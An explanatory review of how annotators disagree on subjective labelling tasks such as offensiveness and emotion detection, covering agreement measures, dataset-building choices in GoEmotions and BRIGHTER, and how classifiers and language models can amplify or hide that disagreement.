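# Subjective labelling tasks: how models reproduce and amplify human disagreement in emotion detection, content moderation and summarisation

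## Tasks on which careful people give different answers

A labelling task is subjective when people can hold different, defensible beliefs about the right answer. Standard examples are judging whether a comment is offensive, which emotion a sentence expresses and how good a summary is. Companies and researchers pay people, called annotators, to label large numbers of examples, then train and test software on the labels. Annotators often disagree, and engineers have traditionally treated the disagreement as noise and settled it by vote. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term human label variation for differences that arise because people genuinely disagree or because more than one reading is plausible. A system trained on the labels may reproduce that variation, erase it, or give one of the answers more often than the annotators did.

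### From five votes to one label

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) gathered five judgements on each of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Three annotators labelled the tweet "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" as not offensive, and two labelled it as offensive. (The paper slightly alters the wording so that nobody can trace the tweet's author.) The tweet uses a violent verb but marks it as metaphorical, so it is hard to say that either group misread it.

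Researchers handle such tweets in much the same way everywhere. They first write a codebook, the instructions and definitions for annotators, which here offered two labels. Annotators then label the tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues hired native speakers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They put one tweet with a known answer into every batch of five and discarded the batch if the worker got it wrong. Researchers then combine the labels by majority vote, so a tweet with three votes for "not offensive" and two for "offensive" is recorded as "not offensive". This becomes the gold label, the one answer the dataset treats as correct. They train a classifier on thousands of texts paired with gold labels, then score how well its outputs match the gold labels on items they held back. If the classifier outputs "offensive" for the Fox News tweet,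 that counts as an error, although two of the five annotators chose the same label.

Close votes like this made up about 28% of the collection, and 43% of the tweets were labelled unanimously. The researchers had deliberately picked hard cases. They estimated that the 400,000 tweets they started from would have been 69% unanimous, 19% split four to one and 12% split three to two. Their best classifier did much worse on close votes, with an F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.57 on three-to-two tweets and 0.86 on unanimous ones. But the narrow majorities were not random. When the researchers replaced the gold labels of the three-to-two tweets with coin flips, the score of a classifier trained only on those tweets fell from 0.64 to 0.51.

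### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. It flatters them when one label is common, since two people who call nearly everything harmless will mostly match without reading a word. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of matches, and P_e is the share expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions.

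Suppose two annotators label 100 comments. Both label 20 "toxic" and 60 "not toxic"; only the first labels another 10 toxic, and only the second labels the remaining 10 toxic. Their observed agreement is 0.80. Each annotator used "toxic" 30 times and "not toxic" 70 times, so by chance they would agree on toxic at a rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and on not toxic at a rate of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, for a total of 0.58. Kappa divides their agreement beyond chance (0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22) by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (1 − 0.58 = 0.42), which gives about 0.52.

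Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If the 80 matches were instead 5 joint "toxic" and 75 joint "not toxic" verdicts, kappa would fall to 0.22. James (2026) calls this the kappa paradox in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, and notes that some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is more stable when one label is much more common than the other. Kappa is also a poor guide to the kind of disagreement. If the same annotator were stricter in all 20 mismatches in the first example, kappa would rise slightly, to 0.55, even though the two annotators would now differ systematically.

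Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha, the other common coefficient, starts from disagreement instead. It divides the amount of disagreement in the labels (D_o) by the amount that chance alone would produce (D_e) and subtracts the result from 1, so alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e. It can be used when labels are missing, and with scales as well as categories. James treats alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators with complete data. This is nearly right, but alpha pools everyone's labels to work out chance, whereas kappa, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, uses each annotator's own proportions. Alpha is 0.53 in both the worked example and its one-sided version.

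These coefficients don't depend on the task alone. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of the same task under the same guidelines, and most of the difference was due to who was on the team.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree because an item is ambiguous, as when sarcasm is written down without a tone of voice or "them" refers to people mentioned in an earlier tweet. The instructions may be vague, so that annotators fill the gaps differently. Annotators may also differ in values or background, so that one reads swearing as casual and another reads it as an insult. Or somebody may have made a mistake. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the causes into data, task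 and annotator factors and stress that these interact. For instance, a reader's background has more influence on the label when a sentence is ambiguous.

How much each cause of disagreement contributes seems to depend on who diagnoses it. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a trained linguist read 2,574 tweets from the collection above on which annotators had disagreed, and named the main reason for each. The linguist attributed 1,699 to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity, 360 to missing information and 12 to carelessness. Carelessness was rare partly because strict screening had already removed careless workers. About 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category, and when a second linguist labelled a sample of 200, agreement with the first had a kappa of 0.59. The scheme has no category for disagreement caused by vague instructions.

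The linguist was also inferring other people's reasons from the text. Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked the annotators themselves. Four people judged 500 pairs of sentences for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another), wrote down their reasons, and later reviewed the labels. On 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%), annotators no longer accepted labels they had given themselves. This was a different task, so the result does not refute the count of 12, but it does suggest that an outside reader can find a good reason for a label that the person who gave it would withdraw. Error still leaves much of the disagreement unexplained. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two public collections of judgements about chatbot answers, in which over 30% of the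 examples contained disagreement and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those.

An annotator's background includes more than demographics. *Who and What?* (2026) attributes much of the variation to individual reactions to particular items, more than to annotators' characteristics or the items alone. A researcher who knew an annotator's age and gender still could not predict how that person would read the Fox News tweet.

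### What a person believes, and how steadily they express it

People also disagree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 people to label 50 items from each of four tasks, then relabel them two weeks later. On offensive language, two people agreed on 68% of items on average, and one person agreed with their own earlier answer on 74%. Across all four tasks, people changed their answers about a quarter of the time. The items were chosen because earlier annotators had split on them, so this rate is probably near the top of the range. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of sexism in Arabic YouTube comments, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) found that annotators repeated their earlier label on 93% of 96 re-tested comments.

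Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, built a statistical framework around this distinction. They treat a label the way survey researchers treat an answer on a questionnaire, as an imperfect measurement of something underneath. For annotator i and item j, the thing underneath is

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

where μ_j is the interpretation the population shares and δ_ij is annotator i's own stable departure from it. The label that person gives on occasion t depends on μ_ij and on three further terms: β_j, the difficulty of the item for anyone; ρ_i, the annotator's standing habits, such as missing subtle cues; and σ_ijt, passing noise such as tiredness. Disagreement in δ is a difference of view. Disagreement in the other terms is a failure to express a view reliably.

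Their examples show that one round of labels cannot distinguish a slip from a real difference in standards. One annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and another never does. Both consider "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" inoffensive, but the second annotator mistakenly marks it offensive on the first pass. After that pass, each comment has one vote each way. Keeping both disagreements as legitimate variation would preserve the mistake, while reducing each comment to a single label would erase the real difference in standards.

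Labelling the same items a second time exposes the slip, but it can't expose a mistake that an annotator makes every time. Both annotators regard sarcasm as offensive, but one of them repeatedly fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss". Their labels therefore keep differing, just as they do in the genuine disagreement over "ridiculous". Only asking the annotator to review the label would distinguish the two cases.

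Chew and colleagues fitted the model to the sentence-pair data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, which include annotators' reviews of their own labels, under two definitions of error. When an error meant a label that departed from the consensus, items varied more than annotators did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When an error meant a label the annotator later withdrew, annotators varied more (1.19, against 0.05 for items). Annotators tended to stand by their readings of ambiguous items even when others read them differently. Labels on these items had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but about a third lower odds of being withdrawn.

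Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one. The evidence tends to support this, but the estimated spread between annotators is rough because it comes from four people. The researchers also derived their ambiguity measure from the annotation patterns, so part of the ninefold effect is built in. They concede that two annotators who regularly agree may be using the same shortcut rather than sharing an outlook.

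Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that steady disagreement signals subjectivity and unsteady disagreement signals ambiguity. But when two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories did not track the agreement scores. The experts also agreed little with each other (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47).

### Inviting opinions or enforcing a rule

Whether δ is worth keeping depends on what the dataset is for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset builders should decide this before labelling begins. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey, which is what a researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one belief, written into the guidelines, whether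 or not they share it. A platform needs this kind of annotation to enforce its own content policy.

In their experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20. The second group applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third, a control group, judged whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech" but received only a short definition. Their agreement was 0.15, and they disagreed on much the same posts as the first group. This is the clearest evidence that vague instructions cause disagreement, because the posts were identical and people were assigned to groups at random. It also means that a dataset may contain personal opinions even if its instructions sound prescriptive.

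A descriptive dataset needs many annotators per item to represent a population, and low agreement does not show whether they did poor work. With a prescriptive dataset, researchers have a reason to investigate disagreements and fix the guidelines, and outsiders can read the rule and object to it. But somebody has to choose the rule, and the labels leave out the views of people who had no say in it. The agreement score of 0.78 shows that annotators can apply one belief consistently, but not whether the belief is a good one. Labels are also hard to trace to the rule, because annotators seldom record which guideline led them to which label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) aims to address this.

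Detailed guidelines do not remove all disagreement either. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave their annotators a definition of sexism, eight illustrated types of it and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist. Every annotator scored at least 95% on clear test cases, but they still disagreed on 34% of all comments. Among the three Moroccan annotators, the share of comments labelled sexist ranged from 33% to 55%. The guidelines seem to have produced agreement on clear cases while leaving annotators to judge borderline ones for themselves.

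### Three senses of amplification

A system trained on or compared with such labels can amplify human disagreement in at least three measurable ways.

A classifier can amplify the majority view among annotators. If annotators split three to two for "not offensive" on each of 100 comments, 60% of their votes are for that label. A classifier that always returns the majority answer gives it to 100% of the comments.

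A classifier can widen the gap between groups. If annotators flag 30% of the comments written in one dialect and 20% of those in another, and the classifier flags 40% and 15%, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 25.

Systems can also differ from one another more than people do. Testing this means comparing pairs of systems with pairs of people on the same items, and the result depends a good deal on the choice of systems. Leonardelli and colleagues ran five classifiers over their tweets and found that they agreed unanimously on about 92% of them, compared with an estimated 69% for people, but all five shared one architecture and one source of training data. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared more varied systems. Their three Egyptian annotators each labelled between 32% and 36% of comments sexist. Classifiers trained on the labels stayed within about 10% of the majority's count, while Fanar,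 an Arabic-centred language model prompted with a few examples, labelled more than twice as many comments sexist as the majority did. Fanar was weak at the task generally, so some of that difference reflects error rather than a different standard for what counts as sexist.

A model can hide disagreement without enlarging one side of it. If a classifier marked 40 of the 100 comments above as offensive and 60 as not, its single verdict on each comment would conceal every split but leave the overall balance of votes unchanged. Often both happen together. Bazaid and Zubiaga asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for a yes or no, and it labelled as sexist 51–59% of the comments that only one annotator in three had called sexist. These verdicts hide the split among annotators and also turn the minority's third of the votes into more than half of the verdicts. The trained classifiers erred more often in the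 other direction, missing 31–56% of the comments that two annotators in three had called sexist. Terra and the better of the trained classifiers had nearly the same score against the gold labels on the combined test set, 0.80 and 0.77.

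## How people label emotion, and where they differ

Annotators who label emotion in texts, recordings or faces disagree much as they do about offensive tweets. One extra reason is that they may not all be thinking of the same person's feelings.

### Whose emotion the label describes

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, gives annotators the example "An earthquake today killed hundreds of people in my home town." The writer may have felt grief, or relief that their own family was safe, and only the writer knows which. A reader will probably guess that the writer felt sadness, but may personally feel pity or fear. The text reports a fact and names no emotion, so an annotator who labels only what it expresses could defend "neutral".

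BRIGHTER defines the label as the emotion most people would think the speaker felt, and does not claim to identify the speaker's true emotion. Annotators can judge what most people would think, but this definition makes the majority's interpretation the correct one. If four annotators take a remark at face value and a fifth correctly detects sarcasm, the fifth annotator's label is wrong under this definition, even though it better matches what the speaker felt.

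Other datasets label each text with the emotion its writer reported. In ISEAR, an international survey, some 3,000 people described emotional events from their own lives, and each of the roughly 8,000 sentences has a single label. Such a dataset contains no disagreement between annotators, but a reader could still find a different emotion in many of the sentences.

Buechel and Hahn (2017) compared judgements of the writer's emotion with judgements of the reader's emotion when they built EmoBank, a set of about 10,000 English sentences that annotators rated on numerical scales, such as how pleasant or intense the emotion was. Annotators agreed more closely, and gave stronger ratings, when they judged the reader's emotion.

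With recorded conversation, researchers can also ask speakers to label their own emotions. IEMOCAP (Busso and colleagues, 2008) contains about twelve hours of scripted and improvised dialogue between ten actors. Three annotators labelled each turn after watching the ones before it, and a majority agreed on one emotion for about three-quarters of the turns. When Busso and Narayanan (2008) had some of the actors label their own recordings, their labels often differed from the outside annotators' and tended to be more specific. Because the speakers were acting, the study compares intended emotion with perceived emotion. People who are not acting may be harder to read.

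### The dispute over faces

Psychologists disagree about whether a face shows what a person feels. Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for an observer to infer the feeling from the facial movement. People express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and a scowl often means something other than anger.

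In the same journal issue, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) replied in *Mapping the Passions* that this evidence mostly tests six emotions against six stock faces. They argued that people recognise dozens of expressions, including the smile of embarrassment, so the failure of the six-way scheme does not show that faces in general carry little information. Cowen and other colleagues later used a neural network to analyse about six million videos from 144 countries, and reported in 2021 that 16 kinds of expression occurred in similar contexts around the world. But the network had learned to recognise expressions from people's labels, so the study is good evidence that observers' categories track something regular about social situations and much weaker evidence about what the people in the videos felt.

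A face dataset therefore has the same ambiguity as a text dataset. Its labels usually record what observers perceived, and a classifier trained on them can exaggerate even a slight lean towards "sad" over "happy".

### GoEmotions

Alan Cowen also worked on the best-known text dataset, *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020). It contains 58,009 English Reddit comments, each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. The researchers chose the 27 after two pilot rounds in which annotators could suggest missing emotions. They dropped boredom, doubt, heartbreak, indifference and calmness, which annotators rarely chose, confused with other emotions or found too hard to detect in text. They acknowledge that dropping such emotions partly explains the agreement in the final data.

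The 82 annotators were all native English speakers from India. They saw each comment without its author or the forum it came from, and marked the emotions they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. If they were not certain of any, they chose "neutral", so that label covers both unemotional comments and comments whose emotion the annotator could not make out. It makes up 26% of all labels. To justify hiring in India, Demszky and colleagues cite evidence that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion in tone of voice along largely the same dimensions, but the two groups may differ more in how they read Reddit slang.

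Three annotators labelled each comment, and two more joined if no two of the three shared a label. At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of comments, and at least three did for 31%. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer breakdown to compare people with language models, and finds that the models' answers were spread quite differently. It reports that all annotators chose the same emotion on 13.6% of texts, partly agreed on 80.0% and shared no label on 6.3%. At least one annotator therefore chose a different label on most of the comments that make up the 94%.

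Agreement also varies greatly by emotion. Demszky and colleagues randomly selected two annotators' ratings for each comment and calculated Cohen's kappa for every label. To find the words most closely tied to each emotion, they measured how many standard deviations a word's frequency under that emotion was above what they would expect if the word were equally common elsewhere.

| Emotion | Kappa | Most closely tied word | Strength of the tie |
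|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 | thanks | 75 |
| Love | 0.56 | love | 76 |
| Amusement | 0.47 | lol | 66 |
| Fear | 0.39 | scared | 16 |
| Annoyance | 0.19 | annoying | 14 |
| Realization | 0.16 | realize | 14 |
| Grief | 0.10 | died | 6 |

People agree most on an emotion when a single word signals it. Rarity partly explains this pattern, since rare labels tend to have lower kappa and weaker links to individual words, and grief is very rare. Rarity doesn't explain annoyance, which is common but has a kappa of only 0.19. Annotators often have to infer annoyance from context, and they had little of it.

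To produce gold labels, the researchers kept every emotion that at least two annotators had chosen and set aside the 3,746 comments with no such emotion. This rule can give the same labels to a comment that annotators disagreed about and one that they agreed expressed several emotions. Suppose that, of five annotators, two choose annoyance, two choose disappointment and one chooses neutral. The comment is labelled "annoyance" and "disappointment", as it would be if all five had agreed that the writer felt both.

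Demszky and colleagues released every annotator's ratings and said the comments without agreement were worth studying, but many later users have worked from the combined labels. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, keeps the 36,308 comments with exactly one label from the 43,410 training comments that passed the filter. More than a third of the 36,308 are labelled neutral, and 39 are labelled grief.

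### BRIGHTER

BRIGHTER contains nearly 100,000 texts labelled for six emotions (anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise) and neutral. Annotators also rate each emotion's intensity from 0 to 3. The researchers count an emotion as present if at least two annotators rated it above zero and the average rating across all annotators exceeds 0.5.

Under this rule, the label depends on the size of the panel and how strong annotators rate the emotion, as well as on how many see it. If two annotators see slight anger (a rating of 1 each) and the others see none, the average is 0.67 on a panel of three and 0.4 on a panel of five, so the text is labelled "anger" only with the panel of three. If the two see moderate anger instead (2 each), the average on the panel of five rises to 0.8 and the text is labelled "anger", although three of the five see none and a majority vote would not have given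 it that label.

The number of annotators varied widely between languages. For English, 122 people took part, with between 5 and 30 labelling each text. For Yoruba, the same three people labelled all 4,989 texts, and at least eleven other languages also had three annotators in total. These panels were small because it is hard to recruit annotators in languages that the big crowdsourcing sites barely serve. Fluent speakers are clearly better than machine translation, but three people cannot show how Yoruba speakers in general perceive emotion.

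The English texts are largely personal stories from Reddit, the Yoruba texts are news, and the Algerian Arabic texts come from a translated novel. About 49% of the English test texts are labelled with more than one emotion, compared with 4% of the Swahili ones. This gap is not enough to show a cultural difference, because the text sources and annotator panels differ along with the language.

Muhammad and colleagues report reliability scores above 60%, which can't be compared directly with the agreement figures for GoEmotions because they measure something different. The researchers split each text's ratings at random into two halves, combined the ratings within each half, and counted how often the halves put the text in the same class, averaging over 1,000 splits. As they explain, this measures how stable the combined label would be if they repeated the annotation. The score tends to rise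 with the number of annotators, even if any two individuals agree no more than before.

### The limit that disagreement puts on accuracy

Disagreement caps the accuracy that any classifier can reach when a researcher scores it against individual people. Let p_i(y) be the share of the annotator population that would give item i the label y. The classifier returns one label, and the researcher compares it with the answer of one annotator drawn at random. If the classifier returns y, it is right with probability p_i(y). It does best by returning the most popular label, so its lowest possible error on the item is

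e_i = 1 − max_y p_i(y)

If 60% of people read a comment as angry and 40% read it as sad, the best single answer is "angry", which matches a randomly chosen annotator's label 60% of the time. More training data would not raise that figure, because the text is the same whoever labels it.

Averaging e_i over all items gives the lowest error rate a classifier could achieve on a dataset. Of the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, 43% were unanimous (an error of 0), about 29% split four to one (0.2) and 28% split three to two (0.4). The average is 0.29 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.17. If the five votes on each tweet exactly matched the split in the wider population, no classifier could agree with a randomly drawn annotator on more than 83% of the tweets.

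The limit applies only to this way of scoring. A classifier scored against majority-vote gold labels can be right on every item where annotators split three to two, so a benchmark score above 83% on that set of tweets would not show superhuman performance.

### Why three annotators are too few to locate the limit

Researchers see only a few votes, not the population shares, and small panels on average underestimate disagreement. Suppose 70% of people would call a comment angry and 30% sad, so that the true minimum error is 0.30. Three annotators will all give the same answer 37% of the time, and the comment will then appear to have no disagreement. Otherwise they will split two to one, giving an estimated error of 0.33. The average estimate is 0.21 with three annotators and 0.25 with five.

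Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined how much this matters for GoEmotions, which has an average of 3.4 annotators per comment. The study groups the 28 labels into seven categories, and separately into four. It takes a widely used public classifier and asks what share of its error is irreducible, meaning that no other classifier could avoid it:

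irreducible share = lowest possible error / classifier's actual error

Inoshita split each comment's annotators into two groups, estimating the limit from one and scoring the classifier on the other, so that the limit wasn't tested on the same votes used to estimate it. With seven categories, the classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time.

The estimated share of the classifier's error that is irreducible depended almost entirely on the estimation method. Taking the observed vote shares at face value gave about 52%, which leaves nearly half of the error open to improvement. Methods that correct for the small number of votes gave between 90% and 103%, which leaves little or none. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible score, so Inoshita treats it as a warning that the estimate may be unreliable.

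Simulations suggest that the true limit lies between the uncorrected estimate and the most aggressively corrected one. Inoshita generated 100 artificial datasets with a known limit and three annotators per item. In every dataset, the confidence interval from the uncorrected method fell entirely below the true value, and the interval from the most aggressive correction fell entirely above it. More annotators narrow the range between the low and high estimates. The range is about 13 percentage points for GoEmotions with seven categories and about 5 for the English part of BRIGHTER, which has 8.5 annotators per text, though the two datasets use different sets of labels.

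Inoshita makes one firm claim, that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible. The calculation involves two cautious choices, both of which lower the estimate. It removes an estimate of annotators' mistakes, and it uses the remaining vote shares without correcting for the small panel. The result was about 38% under the standard settings and just under 34% under the least favourable ones. In tests with artificial data, the procedure overestimated annotators' mistakes when there were only about three annotators, which supports reading the figure as a minimum.

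The claim seems sound, but what counts as "irreducible" depends on the annotators, instructions and categories used, and on the comments being shown without context. Some of the disagreement might have disappeared if the annotators had seen the whole conversation. The figure also depends on the classifier, because a worse one makes more avoidable errors. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, prompted with eight examples, the cautious estimate was 28.5%.

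Inoshita's separate limits for each emotion can be low because a label is rare, even when people disagree about when it applies. The paper puts the lowest possible error in deciding whether a comment expresses grief at 0.3% and lists grief among the "rare, high-agreement emotions", but grief has the lowest kappa in GoEmotions. Only about 0.3% of labels are grief, so a classifier that always answered "no" would come very close to the limit.

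### Judgements of distress

Similar disagreements arise when the stakes are much higher. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes an update to GPT-5 meant to improve its answers to people in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to conversations involving serious mental health situations, and OpenAI reports that they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time.

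These clinicians were judging replies rather than labelling the user's emotion, but their judgement of a reply depends partly on how they read the user's state. The figures are also raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. If each clinician approved half of the replies, 71–77% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.42–0.54.

The same reasoning about limits applies to 74% agreement, the middle of the range. If clinicians were unanimous on some responses and evenly divided on the rest, a grader that always gave the most common clinical verdict would match a randomly chosen clinician 74% of the time. If every response divided them in the same proportion, the grader would match about 85% of the time. OpenAI's automated tests scored the updated model as 91–97% compliant in the three areas it examined: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional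 reliance on AI. Those scores measure compliance with the company's own written guides, not how often a given clinician would approve of the responses.

### European limits on emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, by the law firm CMS, gives the examples of a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition, and a school or university that uses emotion recognition in admissions tests. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the science, noting that people express emotion differently across cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about faces.

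Emotion recognition in other settings remains legal, but it can fall into the Act's "high-risk" class, which carries duties such as risk assessment. Those duties were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and added new prohibitions (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The ban in workplaces and education still stands.

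The ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text. *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, an article in the trade magazine HRD, reports that the Commission's guidelines do cover inference from keystrokes, so an employer may not infer an employee's mood from the way they type. An employer could run a classifier trained on GoEmotions over the wording of staff messages without breaching the ban, though data protection law would still apply.

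## How people judge offensive speech, and where they differ

Moderation datasets often use one label, such as "toxic" or "offensive", to cover four different questions. Does the comment offend the annotator? Would it offend the people it is about? Does it break a stated rule? Should a platform remove it?

Judgments of a single comment can vary with the reader and the rule being applied. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) gives the example "I hate when guys call their girls bitches and hoes," from a comment that goes on to tell men to respect their girlfriends. Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive. Someone who dislikes the two insults may find the comment offensive, although the writer quotes them only to condemn them. The women it is about may feel defended. A forum rule against obscene language would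 probably cover the comment, while a rule against attacks on women would not. A moderator who thinks it breaks the obscenity rule might still leave it up, because removing it would silence someone who was objecting to abuse.

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked people separately how toxic a comment was, whether they personally wanted to see it, and whether it should be allowed online. Participants did not want to see 37% of the comments they had rated at least slightly toxic. They thought 70% of the comments they did not want to see should be removed from the internet. About 30% of participants would not have removed anything, and a tenth of those had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". A platform that removed everything its annotators called toxic would therefore remove far more than those annotators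 wanted removed.

Annotators who don't belong to the group a comment targets can only guess whether it would offend that group. Group membership seems to affect ratings. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other annotators did.

### Asking about features and asking about violations

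The wording of a question can change people's judgments even when a rule depends only on an item's visible features. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used four simple codes, covering clothing at an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and forum comments. Each code listed three features, any one of which made an item a violation. The forum code listed threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion.

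One group of participants said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if the participant answered yes for any feature. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Each group made 20 judgements on each of 2,000 items per code. Logically, the two procedures should give the same share of violations.

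The feature questions led to more findings of violations under all four codes. The difference was 15–20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. Only 3.5% of comments received significantly different verdicts from the two groups, compared with 37.8% of meals, so the effect for online comments is real but much smaller than the headline finding might suggest. Telling the feature group what the judgement was for did not remove the difference, and for comments it raised the share with significantly different verdicts to about 10%.

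Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people worry more about wrongly accusing someone than about wrongly describing something. Elementary decision theory shows how this would produce the gap. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability p that a comment counts as obscene. Let C_FP be the cost of wrongly saying yes and C_FN the cost of wrongly saying no. The annotator keeps the expected cost lowest by saying yes when

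p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold is 0.5 if a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, and 0.67 if a false accusation is twice as bad. In the second case, an annotator who is 60% sure would say that the comment contains obscene language but does not break the rule against it.

This remains a conjecture because the experiment did not measure these costs, but some simpler explanations fit less well. People who had seen the rule also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Asking three questions could inflate the number of violations by giving participants three chances to say yes, but that does not readily explain the lower rates for individual features. Neither the wording of the question (violation or compliance) nor the order in which participants gave their verdict and marked the features made a significant difference.

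Classifiers trained on the feature-based labels were harsher too. They wrongly flagged more items under all four codes, measured against the verdicts of people who had seen the rule. On comments, training a small language model on rule-based labels instead of feature-based ones improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature-based labels and switching to a larger model improved accuracy by only 2.1%. Results for comments varied considerably between training runs, and the accuracy gap was not significant in some statistical tests.

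Detailed guidelines may not prevent this. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that even the prescriptive annotators in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, who followed a long definition of hate speech, judged whether a post was hateful, not whether it violated a policy. A platform that wants to reproduce its moderators' verdicts should ask annotators for verdicts. If it thinks its moderators are too lenient in borderline cases, it might prefer the feature questions, but it should expect more removals.

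### Who calls more comments toxic

Kumar and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, and each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or the forum 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments, but the researchers had chosen more of the kinds of comment that split people in a pilot. Even when all five considered a comment toxic, they chose identical categories for it, such as "insult" or "threat", in only 0.4% of cases.

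The researchers then estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would rate a random comment "moderately toxic" or worse, holding the other traits constant.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
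| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 |

An odds ratio of 1.64 means the odds of flagging a comment are 64% higher, which works out to less than 64% more flags. If a person who is not LGBTQ+ flags 20% of comments, their odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 1.64 gives odds of 0.41, so an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ person would flag about 29%. The same calculation gives 32% for someone who considers religion very important and 22% for a member of a racial or ethnic minority.

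Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been harassed sympathise with other targets, while those who have often seen harassment become used to it. Both explanations are plausible, but participants answered questions about their own experiences after rating the comments. Someone who had just rated several comments as toxic may have been more likely to remember being harassed.

### Beliefs matter more for some kinds of comment

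Politics made almost no difference across Kumar and colleagues' mixture of comments, but it mattered considerably when Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues separated comments by type in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). They asked 641 people in the United States to complete questionnaires about their beliefs and rate 15 posts: five expressing prejudice against Black people, five written in African American English and five containing swear words but no slurs.

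More conservative participants found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and the swearing more offensive (0.17). These opposite tendencies could cancel out in a mixed collection of posts, which may be why Kumar and colleagues found no overall difference between conservatives and liberals.

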